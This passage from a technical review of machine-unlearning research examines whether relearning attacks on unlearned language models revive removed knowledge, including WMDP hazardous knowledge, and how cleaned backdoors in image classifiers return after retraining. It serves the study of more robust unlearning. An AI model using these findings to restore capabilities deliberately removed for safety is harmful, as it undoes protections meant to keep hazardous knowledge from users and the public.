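The measure is applied separately to forget-set text, to related text whose content the model should still know, and to general text. It therefore shows which subjects a change affects, but not which layers the change is in.

One study applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B to remove the hazardous knowledge tested by WMDP, then ran relearning on 11 of the resulting models with the same training budget.

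| Unlearned models | Shift on forget text | Shift on general text | Accuracy regained on forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that barely changed | Up to 0.08% | Up to 0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Five with changes mostly near the target, including RMU, NPO and DPO | 6.1% to 7.6% | 0.2% to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Three with damage throughout, including gradient ascent and gradient difference | 2.8% to 14.2% | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

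Across the 11 models, those with larger shifts on forget-set text tended to regain more accuracy (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.030). This is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the models had forgotten almost nothing, so they had little to regain, and three had collapsed, so relearning could not restore them within the budget. Among the other five, the shifts are similar, but the gains vary fivefold.

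The gains also depend on how much accuracy a model had lost. Of the five, RMU and a variant called Adaptive-RMU had lost the most accuracy on the forget set, and they regained the most, 27 and 30 points. This may be mostly because models that changed more had more to recover.

Ataee and Triantafillou write that a shift may reflect removal, suppression or rerouting, and that nobody has a ground truth for where knowledge sits in the weights. The correlation is between the shift and accuracy, so it does not show whether relearning reversed the shift.

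### How localised suppressors are

Researchers have found suppressors that they could remove as a unit mainly in the small models Jain and colleagues studied, and only in some of those. In larger language models, the suppressor usually seems to consist of small changes to many weights. Lee, Bai and colleagues observed this directly for DPO, as did Yang and colleagues, and the effect of four-bit rounding suggests that the same is true of several unlearning methods.

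Weight changes spread across a model can have a concentrated effect. In the models of Hong and colleagues, most of the effect appeared in the coefficients of the last few layers. In the biography experiment of Palit and colleagues, the effect was a single shared shift in the activations. Whether a suppressor counts as local therefore depends on whether one looks at weights or activations, and a narrow effect does not imply that only a few weights changed.

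Researchers have examined too few models and methods to estimate reliably how often each pattern occurs. The same method can also behave differently across models and benchmarks. In the TRIAGE experiments, RMU barely changed the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model. In the Llama models it affected forget-set text most, while in Zephyr-7B it affected related text at least as much as forget-set text. NPO changed related text more than the target on WMDP, but on MUSE's books its shift was 13.3% for the target and 0.03% for related text.

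### Whether relearning reverses the located change

The closest direct check is in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. Its researchers recorded the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set text and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary most. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and a long tail of minor ones accounts for the rest. For each direction they compared activations in the original model (h_o), the suppressed model (h_u) and the relearned model (h_r):

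recovery ratio = (h_u − h_r) / (h_u − h_o)

with each difference measured along that direction. If an activation goes from 10 to 2 during unlearning and back to 9.4 during relearning, the ratio is 7.4/8, or 0.93.

Unlearning had moved the activations mostly along the dominant directions, and relearning moved them back, often by more than 90%. Recovery along the minor directions was much lower. A simplified model of training, which treats the network as linear in its weights, predicts this pattern. After T relearning steps,

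recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along the direction and c is a constant. If a direction with variance 1 has recovered 90%, a direction with variance 0.01 has recovered only about 2%.

This is evidence that relearning reverses what unlearning did to the activations, but it has two weaknesses. The ratio is unreliable for the minor directions because unlearning barely moved them, so its denominator is close to zero. *RepSelect* also reports that the dominant directions are largely shared with harmless text, so part of the return could be a general repair that would occur in any damaged model.

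If relearning mainly undoes changes along the dominant directions, unlearning along other directions should hold up better, and the researchers tested this too. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%, one unlearning method lowered accuracy to 27.3%, but relearning restored it to 55.8%. When they removed the dominant directions from the gradient during unlearning, accuracy after relearning was 37.2%, and when they removed them from the loss as well, it was 31.6%. General knowledge stayed almost the same. Removing them from the loss alone helped much less, leaving accuracy at 52.0%. These results support their account of relearning, but the knowledge could still be intact beneath a suppressor that is harder to undo.

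Lee, Kim and Jo trained their TOFU models on the forget set for one epoch. The suppressed models' written answers recovered far more than the control learned, but the depth score, which is computed from the intermediate layers, changed by nearly the same amount in both. They infer that relearning quickly realigned the output and did little to the knowledge deeper in the network. However, each comparison included only models already classed as unlearned by the score being compared. For the depth score, these were the models with the least knowledge left to recover, so the contrast between the two results is weaker than it seems.

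Both studies compare activations or scores derived from them. For large language models, no study appears to have measured the layer-by-layer cosine similarity between the suppression update and the relearning update, or put a located suppressor back into a relearned model to see whether the capability disappears again.

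## Whether relearned models return to their original weights

Accounts of relearning often say that it returns the weights to their original values after suppression has moved them away. Researchers have mostly measured how far the suppressed model's weights are from the original's before relearning, and in some experiments this distance predicts how easily the capability returns. There is much less evidence about how the weights change during relearning.

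### Distance, direction and the straight line between models

The distance between two models is the length of the difference between their weights:

‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ = √(Σ (θ₁,ᵢ − θ₂,ᵢ)²)

Together with the cosine between the suppression update u_s and the relearning update u_r, the lengths of the two updates determine how close the relearned model is to the original:

‖θ_relearned − θ_original‖² = ‖u_s‖² + ‖u_r‖² + 2 · cos(u_s, u_r) · ‖u_s‖ · ‖u_r‖

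If the weight changes from fine-tuning and relearning have a negative cosine, the closest the relearned model can get to the original weights is √(1 − cos²) times its distance from them before relearning. With a cosine of −0.9, relearning can cut that distance to 44% of its starting value, but with a cosine of −0.5 only to 87%.

Linear mode connectivity concerns the models in between. The experimenter mixes two sets of weights in varying proportions,

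θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ_original + t · θ_relearned, for t from 0 to 1

and tests each mixture. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, use the standard condition that the loss never rises above a straight line drawn between its values at the two ends:

L(θ(t)) ≤ (1 − t) · L(θ_original) + t · L(θ_relearned)

They measure the height of a barrier as the highest loss along the path minus the larger of the two end values.

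If relearning returned a model to its original weights, its distance from those weights would shrink almost to zero, the cosine between the fine-tuning and relearning updates would be close to −1, and the loss would stay low along the straight line between the original and relearned weights. Training always moves the weights somewhat, so a fair reference point for the distance is how far the original model moves under the same relearning.

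A model can also regain its old behaviour without returning to its original weights. In the earlier example of a model that outputs (a + b)·x, one copy has a suppressor and the other has a deleted mechanism. Relearning reduces each copy's distance from the original weights from 1 to 0.71, the cosine is −0.71, and the loss is zero along the whole line between the original and relearned weights. All three measures are the same for the two copies, although only the copy with the suppressor kept its mechanism.

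A loss barrier between two models doesn't prove that their mechanisms differ. A model that outputs a·b·x behaves the same with a = b = 1 as with a = b = −1, but halfway between these settings both weights are zero, so the model outputs zero for every x.

### Revival by training on the retain set alone

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (*From Dormant to Deleted*, 2025) studied the link between distance and relearning in image classifiers, where they could compare every suppressed model with one that had never seen the forgotten images. They trained ResNet-18, a standard network with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, then made it forget 500 of them. The comparison model started from the same random weights and trained only on the other 49,500.

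Siddiqui and colleagues ran the experiment with two sets of images to forget, one containing a tenth of the airplanes and the other drawn from all ten classes. They unlearned each set for 100 epochs, then relearned for 10 epochs on the whole retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten images. They measured accuracy on the forgotten images left out of relearning.

Several methods, including SCRUB and training on random labels, brought accuracy on the forgotten airplanes down to about 50%, the level of the control. After training on the retain set alone, which contained no forgotten images, these models classified nearly 100% of the forgotten airplanes correctly, while the control stayed at about 50%. What the retain set taught about airplanes in general did not help the control, so the suppressed models must have kept something about the specific images. The result was similar when the forgotten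 images came from all classes, so it does not depend on the models becoming more likely to answer "airplane".

This contrast holds only for atypical images, such as airplanes that do not look much like other airplanes. Siddiqui and colleagues selected them using published scores of how consistently networks classify each image without having trained on it. With typical airplanes, the control was almost perfect before any relearning, so relearning could not show a difference. Randomly chosen images gave nearly the same result, because most images are typical. Atypical images are like the arbitrary birthdays in Deeb and Roger's tests, because models cannot work out the answer from other training data.

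The retain images helped the model recover the forgotten images partly because it had already trained on both. When Siddiqui and colleagues used CIFAR-10's test images instead, the model recovered the forgotten images somewhat less, particularly when the relearning data included few or none of them. One possible reason is that unlearning had disturbed the model's memory of its training images generally, and retraining on some of them repaired part of the memory they share.

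The replication on Imagenette, a collection of larger photographs, is weaker. After retain-only training, SCRUB's accuracy on the images it was meant to forget rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, while the control's fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. But SCRUB had forgotten little to begin with, and the accuracies before relearning are all consistent with a test set of 77 images, which would make the rise about six images.

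### Distance and connectivity as predictors of resistance

Siddiqui and colleagues then tested whether a suppressed model's distance from the original weights predicts its resistance to relearning, using a ResNet-18 and twelve unlearning methods. SCRUB, random labels and Circuit Breakers (which pushes activations on the forget set away from their original direction) moved the weights only a little, and relearning undid these methods most easily. Methods that shrink the weights during training on the retain set moved the model further, and relearning recovered less performance on the forgotten images. The comparison is between rankings on a logarithmic chart, with no correlation coefficient.

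Linear connectivity gave a similar but less reliable prediction. Siddiqui and colleagues found no barrier between the original model and the SCRUB model, but they did find one between the original and the more resistant models, and between the original and the control. One of their own methods, which deliberately raises the loss halfway between the original and unlearned models, produced a larger barrier than other methods but moved the weights relatively little. On CIFAR-10, it resisted relearning less well than the methods that increased the distance from the original weights.

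The effect of distance can also be tested by moving the weights deliberately. Weight Distortion does this by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then training on the retain set. Across 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the model by about 0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66. Its results are compared with those of Catastrophic Forgetting, which trains on the retain set while shrinking the weights, without adding noise.

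| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Accuracy on forgotten images before relearning | After training on the retain set | Test accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 93.4% |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

Moving the model far from its original weights made it more resistant to relearning but reduced its accuracy on ordinary images. Another method, which directly maximises that distance, also worked on ResNet-18 but was vulnerable on the larger ResNet-34 when Siddiqui and colleagues reused the same settings.

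The intervention doesn't isolate distance as the cause. Noise damages whatever the weights encode, and the training that follows rebuilds the classifier from the retain set, much as retraining from scratch would. The noise may also change the curvature of the loss. Tran and Woo add it for that reason, since networks usually have a higher condition number at initialisation than after training. Their bound on relearning delay has no term for distance.

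Rounding a model's weights did not always undo unlearning, even when the weights were close to the originals. Rounding to four bits restored forgotten text in the language models of Zhang and colleagues. In the image classifiers, rounding had almost no effect on the forgotten images until about eight bits, when the classifier itself collapsed. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that the results differ because unlearning changes each weight less in language models, which have many more weights.

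### Which weights moved

*Distance Is Not Enough* challenges plain distance as a predictor in language models. Its argument starts from the gradient of a single weight in a linear layer:

∂L/∂W_ij = δ_i · x_j

Here x_j is the activation of input channel j, and δ_i measures how sensitive the loss is to output i. If x_j is zero on all the relearning data, the gradient is zero and relearning cannot change the weight. So if unlearning changes weights whose inputs are active on forgotten text but not on retained text, those changes should survive training on the retain set. That training can reverse changes to weights whose inputs are active on both kinds of text.

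The researchers turned this into a score, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap or FRAG. Let x_j^f and x_j^r be the average sizes of the activation on forget and retain text. The importance of a weight to each kind of text is

F_ij = |W_ij| · x_j^f / x_j^r

R_ij = |W_ij| · x_j^r / x_j^f

with a tiny constant in each denominator to avoid division by zero. If D holds the squared change that unlearning made to each weight, then

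FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

A high score means that unlearning mainly changed weights critical to the forget set and spared those critical to the retain set. Like distance, the score can be computed without relearning.

They tested both predictors on versions of Llama 3.2 with about one and three billion weights that had unlearned TOFU's fictitious authors. They measured recovery as the rise in extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word when given the rest. The table gives the predictors' rank correlations with this rise after relearning on forget and retain data together. A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery.

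| Models compared | Distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| One billion weights | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| Three billion weights | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| Both sizes (30 models) | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| Both sizes, without the researchers' own method (24 models) | −0.10 | −0.74 |

With 30 models, a correlation of −0.36 is barely distinguishable from no correlation. Individual comparisons show why distance predicts recovery so poorly. In the smaller Llama, NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far (0.75 and 0.77), but relearning raised extraction strength by an average of 0.12 after NPO and 0.42 after RMU, across three kinds of relearning. In the larger Llama, a method that prunes neurons moved the weights 127 times as far as NPO did, but the pruned model regained about twice as much as the NPO model.

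A model can move far from its original weights without forgetting much. Adding random noise to the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with 14 billion weights, moved it almost as far from the original (a distance of 404) as pruning selected weights did (443). The noisy model still answered 56.2% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 58.3% for the original. Its accuracy did not rise during relearning, but it had lost almost none to begin with. Its FRAG score was about a twentieth of the pruned model's.

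However, the correlation of −0.78 does not confirm the gradient argument, because the relearning data included the forget set, which activates the channels assumed to be inactive in that argument. As the researchers acknowledge, FRAG also separates pruning from ordinary fine-tuning much better than it separates fine-tuning methods. RMU had the highest average FRAG score of the four fine-tuning methods in both models, although it should have had the lowest because it allowed the most recovery. The score may partly reflect that pruning does more lasting damage.

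The conflict with Siddiqui and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because their most vulnerable classifiers and most of their resistant ones had forgotten to roughly the same degree. Differences in how much there was to recover therefore did not obscure the effect of weight distance. How change is measured also matters. In the experiments of Ataee and Triantafillou, larger shifts on forget-set text went with more recovery (correlation 0.76 without the collapsed models), the opposite of the pattern for weight distance in image classifiers. This was partly because some models had forgotten almost nothing.

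### The path from the original to the suppressed model

Cheng and Amiri examined how forgetting develops by mixing the weights of a language model with those of its unlearned version, in steps along the straight line between them, and testing each mixture on the MUSE benchmark. The mixtures behaved like the original model for much of the way, and strong forgetting appeared only after that. Word-for-word recall fell before the ability to answer questions about the text did.

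If forgetting occurs late on this line, relearning would need to reverse only part of the suppression update to restore the old behaviour. A model could then regain the capability quickly while staying much closer to its suppressed weights than to its original ones. Cheng and Amiri do not test this prediction because their line ends at the unlearned model.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, found a related pattern for backdoors. A backdoor is a trigger, such as a small patch in an image, that makes a classifier give an answer chosen by an attacker. They removed backdoors from classifiers with several existing methods, then retrained each classifier for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. The backdoors soon worked again, except where they had been removed by fine-tuning on images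 with the real trigger and correct labels. In one ResNet-18 experiment with that method, the trigger worked 1.3% of the time on average before retraining and 2.2% after. The same retraining did not teach the trigger to classifiers that had never had a backdoor.

Min and colleagues interpolated between the weights of each cleaned classifier and its backdoored version. For the classifiers whose backdoor returned with retraining, the trigger's success rate rose by more than 20 points once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. For the classifier that resisted retraining, it stayed at 2% or less until they made up more than 80%. Min and colleagues describe "error barriers" between the two versions, but they plot the error on trigger images, which is near zero at the backdoored end and near 100% at the cleaned end. The error has to rise in between, so the rise is not a barrier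 in Cheng and Amiri's sense.

The lines that Min and colleagues plot end at models they had cleaned but not yet retrained, so they don't show where retraining moves the weights. They say some cleaned models resist relearning the backdoor because retraining struggles to "revert" a distant model to the region of the backdoored one. The evidence fits this explanation, but retraining could instead be finding a new solution near the cleaned model, which would be harder to find if cleaning had destroyed more of the backdoor.

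Even if someone found a low-loss path between the original and relearned models, it would be only modest evidence that the weights had returned to their original values. Fine-tuned models often stay in the same low-loss region as the pretrained weights, and relearning is short, so there may be no barrier between the two models whether or not the old mechanism survived. When Cheng and Amiri compared pairs of unlearned models, barriers also shrank as models grew. With a tenth of TOFU as the forget set, the largest barrier averaged 2.9 for a model with one billion weights and 0.0 for one with eight billion, although smoother paths coincided with poorer unlearning.

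Connected models can also differ in ways that the loss does not measure. Cheng and Amiri follow earlier work in treating linear connectivity as a sign of shared mechanisms, so they conclude that every unlearning method they tested except NPO works differently from retraining without the forget set. But on a smooth path between two models unlearned with RMU, scores on the forget and retain sets hardly changed while a measure of privacy leakage varied between −100 and 100. The original and a relearned model might differ in similar ways even if a low-loss line connects them.

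### Where relearned models end up

No study appears to report the distance between a relearned model and its original, or to test whether the two are linearly connected. The distances that predict resistance to relearning were all measured on the suppressed model before relearning. Treating them as evidence that relearned models return to their original weights requires assuming that relearning reverses the path fine-tuning took.

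The nearest thing to direct evidence is a measurement of the direction in which the weights move. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used NPO to remove WMDP's hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model further. The cosine between the later update and the unlearning update was −0.41, so the weights moved partly back toward their original values. But at that cosine, they can get no closer to those values than 91% of their distance after unlearning, however long the fine-tuning lasts.

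Wang and colleagues also tested a version of NPO with a penalty designed to make unlearning insensitive to later fine-tuning. The cosine there was 0.09, so fine-tuning moved the model slightly further from the original. The difference fits their finding that the penalty makes unlearned knowledge harder to revive. They report the cosines without naming the fine-tuning data or giving the lengths of the updates. Each cosine also covers all the weights at once, which could hide a full reversal of the few changes that mattered.

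In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained the NPO model for one epoch on 60 examples from the forget set. Its accuracy on WMDP rose from 48% to 63%, close to the original model's 64%. If the cosine between the relearning and unlearning updates was also about −0.41 in this test, the model regained almost all of its lost accuracy while its weights stayed at least 91% as far from the original weights as they were before relearning. With the penalty, accuracy rose only from 44% to 50%.

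The pruning results in *Distance Is Not Enough* allow a firmer calculation. Pruning neurons moved the Llama model with 3.2 billion weights a distance of 192 from the original, averaged over three sizes of forget set. Relearning on the forget set took about 50 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ with a variant of Adam, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step. Each weight could therefore move by about 0.0005, and the whole model by at most about 0.0005 × √3,200,000,000 ≈ 28, so at least 85% of the distance to the original must have remained.

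Relearning raised the pruned model's extraction strength from 0.19 to 0.43. The same training raised it only from 0.06 to 0.09 in a control that had never seen the forgotten authors, so the pruned model had kept something the control lacked. It regained part of the lost capability without returning to its original weights.

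## Whether relearned models return to their original representations

Many different sets of weights can carry out the same computation, so a relearned model might work as it originally did even if its weights never return to their original values. Researchers can check this by running the original and relearned models on the same texts and comparing their activations, or representations. The activations should move back towards their original values if relearning mainly weakens a suppressor, but may settle somewhere else if it builds a new mechanism. A layer produces thousands of numbers for every token, so researchers have to compare summaries of them, and models that know different facts can look nearly identical in all the common summaries.

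### Four measures and what they leave out

Xu and colleagues used four measures in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. Two of them rest on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. PCA similarity compares the leading direction c in the two models:

PCA similarity = cos(c_original, c_relearned)

A value near 1 means the activations vary mostly along the same line. It doesn't reflect variation in any other direction or show where each text falls along the line.

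PCA distance measures how far the average activation has shifted. Let m₁ and m₂ be its coordinates along the original model's first two principal components, and Δm₁ and Δm₂ the differences between the two models. For each layer,

PCA distance = √(Δm₁² + Δm₂²)

and Xu and colleagues average this over the layers. If relearning swapped the activations for two authors, the model would confuse the authors, but the average would not move and the distance would be zero. The distance also has no fixed scale, because some models have larger activations than others.

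Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares which inputs the two models treat as similar. Let X hold the original model's activations, one row per input, with the average row subtracted, and let K_X = XXᵀ. Each entry of K_X measures how similar two inputs are in that model, and K_Y is the same for the other model. Then

CKA = Tr(K_X K_Y) / √(Tr(K_X²) · Tr(K_Y²))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating all the activations in the same way leaves K unchanged, so CKA would still be 1 even if later layers could no longer use the rotated activations.

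CKA also gives most of its weight to the directions with the most variance. Suppose activations vary along two independent directions, with variances of 100 and 1, and the relearned model matches the original along the first but has unrelated values along the second. CKA is then 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. If the second direction encodes the forgotten fact, the score is almost perfect even though the fact is missing. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) traces this weighting to a squaring step in CKA that angular Procrustes, another similarity measure, does not have.

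The problem also appears in real networks. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) proposed judging similarity measures by how well they track changes in behaviour. According to a survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), one such test removed principal components from a model's activations, and CKA remained high even after accuracy had fallen by more than 15 percent. Other researchers altered several layers to produce CKA values they had chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the model's behaviour, so a low CKA does not necessarily mean that behaviour has changed.

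The last measure is the Fisher information, which Ataee and Triantafillou also used. For each weight w_i it is

F_i = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂w_i)²

where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the correct output y for input x. Xu and colleagues plot a histogram of these values for each layer. If the histogram shifts towards zero, the model's predictions have become less sensitive to its weights. Two models can have the same histogram even if different weights matter in each.

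### Unlearning once and unlearning a hundred times

Xu and colleagues worked mainly with two models, training Yi-6B to forget scientific abstracts and computer code and Qwen2.5-7B to forget mathematics problems. They used six main methods: gradient ascent alone, gradient ascent with each of two ways of protecting the retain set, NPO with and without such protection, and training on random labels. They applied each method either once or to as many as 100 deletion requests in a row, then retrained the models on the forgotten texts.

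After a single unlearning request with gradient ascent on Yi-6B, CKA with the original model stayed close to 1 in all layers, and the small shifts in the leading directions of the activations disappeared with relearning. This is weak evidence that relearning restores the original representations, because unlearning had barely changed them. A model that had never read the forgotten texts might also have a CKA close to 1 with the original, because the two would process ordinary prose and code in much the same way.

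Repeated unlearning requests did far more damage. The table shows Yi-6B after 100 rounds of gradient ascent at three learning rates. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. Each cell gives the figures before and after relearning, in that order.

| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | PCA distance on forget-set text |
|---|---|---|---|
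| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05% → 2.1% | 0% → 1.8% | 133 → 105 |

At the two lower rates, relearning reversed about 80% to 90% of the shift in the average activation. It also restored accuracy on the retain set, although the relearning data contained only forgotten texts. Those texts are far too few to teach a model general language from scratch, so its general language ability must have survived, and relearning repaired whatever had blocked it. The result is weaker evidence that the specific content of the forgotten texts survived, because a model that had never seen them might predict them nearly as well, and Xu and colleagues did not include such a control.

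At the highest learning rate, neither accuracy nor activations returned to their original levels. The number of unlearning requests mattered as much as the learning rate. After six requests at 3 × 10⁻⁵, relearning brought forget-set accuracy from 36.3% back to 70.5%.

Xu and colleagues sort these outcomes into four regimes. Forgetting is catastrophic if accuracy falls sharply on both the forget set and the retain set, and reversible if relearning restores forget-set accuracy almost to its original level. By these definitions, a single request causes reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. A hundred rounds of gradient ascent cause catastrophic forgetting, which is reversible at the two lower rates and irreversible at the highest. Developers want irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, which permanently removes the target and leaves everything else intact.

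Xu and colleagues set no numerical boundaries between the regimes and acknowledge that doing so is hard. One of their examples of reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting is a model that went through six unlearning requests with NPO. Its forget-set accuracy was 71.6% before relearning and 71.2% after, so relearning did not reverse any forgetting.

### Distance as a forecast of recovery

At the lowest and highest learning rates in the table, gradient ascent had ruined Yi-6B's accuracy, but the PCA distance was about fourteen times larger at the highest. Xu and colleagues therefore propose the distance as a way to predict, before any relearning, whether a capability can come back. For gradient ascent on a single model the prediction works well. Their results for two other models show where it fails:

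| Model and method | Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy | PCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 75.2% → 77.2% | 25.9 → 1.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 48.4% → 77.0% | 40.4 → 10.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0% → 77.2% | 2.6 → 0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 20.6% → 43.6% | 1.3 → 1.0 |

In the first row, the activations moved a long way although the model had forgotten almost nothing. In the second, accuracy recovered but a quarter of the shift remained. The two Llama rows, whose distances are on the same scale, are the hardest to reconcile with the forecast because the model with the larger distance recovered completely and the other did not.

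The distance does shrink as accuracy recovers during relearning. Xu and colleagues relearned one Yi-6B model, whose forget-set accuracy had fallen to zero, on varying amounts of different texts. A tenth of the forget set raised its accuracy to 67.3% and cut the distance from 31.7 to 8.5. The same amount of retain-set text had almost no effect on either. Unrelated text worked slowly, but an amount equal to the whole forget set raised accuracy to 65.7% and cut the distance to 9.1. Rounding the weights to four bits, which restored knowledge of forgotten books in the models of Zhang and colleagues, changed neither this model's zero accuracy nor its distance.

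### Accuracy above the original

Some relearned models did better on the forget set than the original model. After 100 requests with the protected version of NPO, relearning brought Yi-6B to 83.8% accuracy, almost five points above the original. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning sharpens the features tied to the forgotten data.

Extra practice is a simpler explanation. Relearning trained the models on the texts used in the test, which would probably raise the original model's score too. At the lowest learning rate, protected NPO had lowered accuracy by half a point at most, yet relearning still took the model to 83.8%. Accuracy on the retain set, which was not in the relearning data, never rose more than 0.1 points above the original. Giving the original model the same training would show whether practice explains the gains. The results after a single request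 fit this explanation less well, because relearning never took those models above their original accuracy, though those runs may have involved less training.

Unlearning with NPO at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 9.0% to 24.1%, and relearning lowered it to 16.5%. The original model solved 80.1% of an easier set of word problems, so its low MATH score may partly reflect how it formatted its answers. If so, changes in the MATH score are a poor guide to whether relearning restored the original mechanism.

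### The seemingly irreversible case

Xu and colleagues found one method that came close to the outcome developers want. It combined gradient difference with WAGLE, which changes only the weights that most influence the result. After 50 unlearning requests, Yi-6B's forget-set accuracy was 37.8%, and relearning on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. At a higher learning rate, accuracy before relearning was 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated text raised it to 31.5%. Unrelated text also raised accuracy by only about five points in Qwen3-8B and seven in Llama-3-8B.

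Xu and colleagues call the forgetting "seemingly" irreversible, and they are right to be cautious because they never relearned these models on any forgotten text. In their other experiments, relearning on a tenth of the forget set restored most of a model's performance. Retain-set text worked much more slowly, even on the gradient ascent model, which we know could recover. That model had reached only 45.2% after relearning on retain-set text equal in size to 60% of the forget set.

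Unrelated text took the gradient ascent model from zero to 65.7% but failed to restore the WAGLE models. This contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the gradient ascent model had lost its general command of language, which any ordinary text can help to repair, while the WAGLE models still had most of theirs. After relearning on the retain set, the WAGLE models had a PCA distance of 9.0, smaller than that of the gradient ascent model at 5 × 10⁻⁶ before it recovered completely. A better test would retrain the WAGLE models on part of the forget set and test them on the rest.

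The forgetting also extended beyond its target. Accuracy on the retain set fell by 9.6 points at the lower learning rate and by 14.1 at the higher one.

### When the leading directions match and the smaller ones do not

PCA similarity, PCA distance and CKA all depend mainly on the leading components, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* shows that relearning restores these most easily. In the experiments on Llama-3.1-8B described earlier, unlearning changed the activations mainly along the first few components, and relearning on 80% of the forget set reversed the change far more there than along the smaller ones. These measurements cover the whole forget set, including the facts used for relearning. The pattern also held for five unlearning methods besides gradient ascent, for forget sets of different sizes and for training through LoRA. A relearned model would therefore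 look almost fully restored on Xu and colleagues' PCA measures and on CKA, whether or not the smaller components had recovered.

The researchers argue that the smaller components hold what is specific to each text. They divide the variation along a component into a share ρ that texts on the same topic have in common and a remainder that differs from text to text. For a batch of B relearning examples, the ratio of useful signal to noise in the gradient is about

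√(B · ρ / (1 − ρ))

With 32 examples, the ratio is 17 if ρ is 0.9 and 0.6 if ρ is 0.01. Relearning some facts should therefore restore what those facts share with the held-out facts and leave the rest almost unchanged. The researchers did not measure ρ, so this is only a proposed explanation for the pattern.

The researchers did test whether it matters which components unlearning changes. When they removed the 32 leading directions from the loss as well as the gradient, accuracy on cybersecurity questions after relearning was 31.6%. When they removed other directions from the loss instead, accuracy was higher, at 37.6% for 32 random directions and 36.9% for the 32 just after the leading ones. On biology the gap was about three points. Changes that avoid the leading directions are thus harder to undo, as we would expect if facts depend partly on the smaller directions.

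In a second experiment, the researchers trained the suppressed model so that its MLP activations matched the original model's on one part of the forget set, rather than training it on answers. They then tested it on the other part. The original model's accuracy was 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology.

| Unlearning method | Cybersecurity, before → after matching | Biology, before → after matching |
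|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.2% → 58.6% | 35.1% → 64.7% |
| Leading directions removed from the gradient | 19.1% → 35.8% | 20.5% → 31.8% |
| Leading directions removed from gradient and loss | 25.8% → 28.7% | 23.9% → 28.0% |

After gradient ascent, restoring the activations for some facts restored the others completely, as would happen if one shared change had suppressed them all. This result is harder to interpret than Deeb and Roger's test because the training signal carried much more information than a list of answers. It included thousands of numbers per token in every layer, all computed by a model that still knew the held-out facts. Unlearning may have deleted the facts in the last row, or it may have hidden them in directions that differ from fact to fact.

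The evidence on whether relearned models return to their original activations comes from the measured recovery ratios, which are averaged over layers on forget-set text. The researchers' formula for the ratio cannot show that they return, because its derivation assumes that relearning moves each component towards its original value and predicts only how fast it gets there.

### The missing comparison with a model that never knew

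High similarity between the original and relearned models is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the original is to a control never trained on the capability. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) included such a control, comparing a base model, the same model after fine-tuning on the facts, and the model after unlearning them. Unlearning shifted the activations for the forgotten questions away from those of the fine-tuned model, mostly in the late layers, but did not return them to those of the base model. The researchers conclude that unlearning suppressed or reorganised the knowledge. Damage unrelated to the facts could also make a model's activations differ from those of both the base and fine-tuned models.

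Matching behaviour doesn't show that a relearned model has returned to its original representations. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026), which compares unlearned models with retrained ones, cites work in which the two kinds of model gave the same outputs but had different representations. The same could be true of a relearned model and its original.

### Whether the answer is still within reach

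*Measure, Don't Optimize* takes another approach. It measures whether the later layers could still turn a suppressed model's activations into the missing answer. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, first estimates how a small change at layer ℓ affects a later layer T, averaged over ordinary text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_T / ∂h_ℓ

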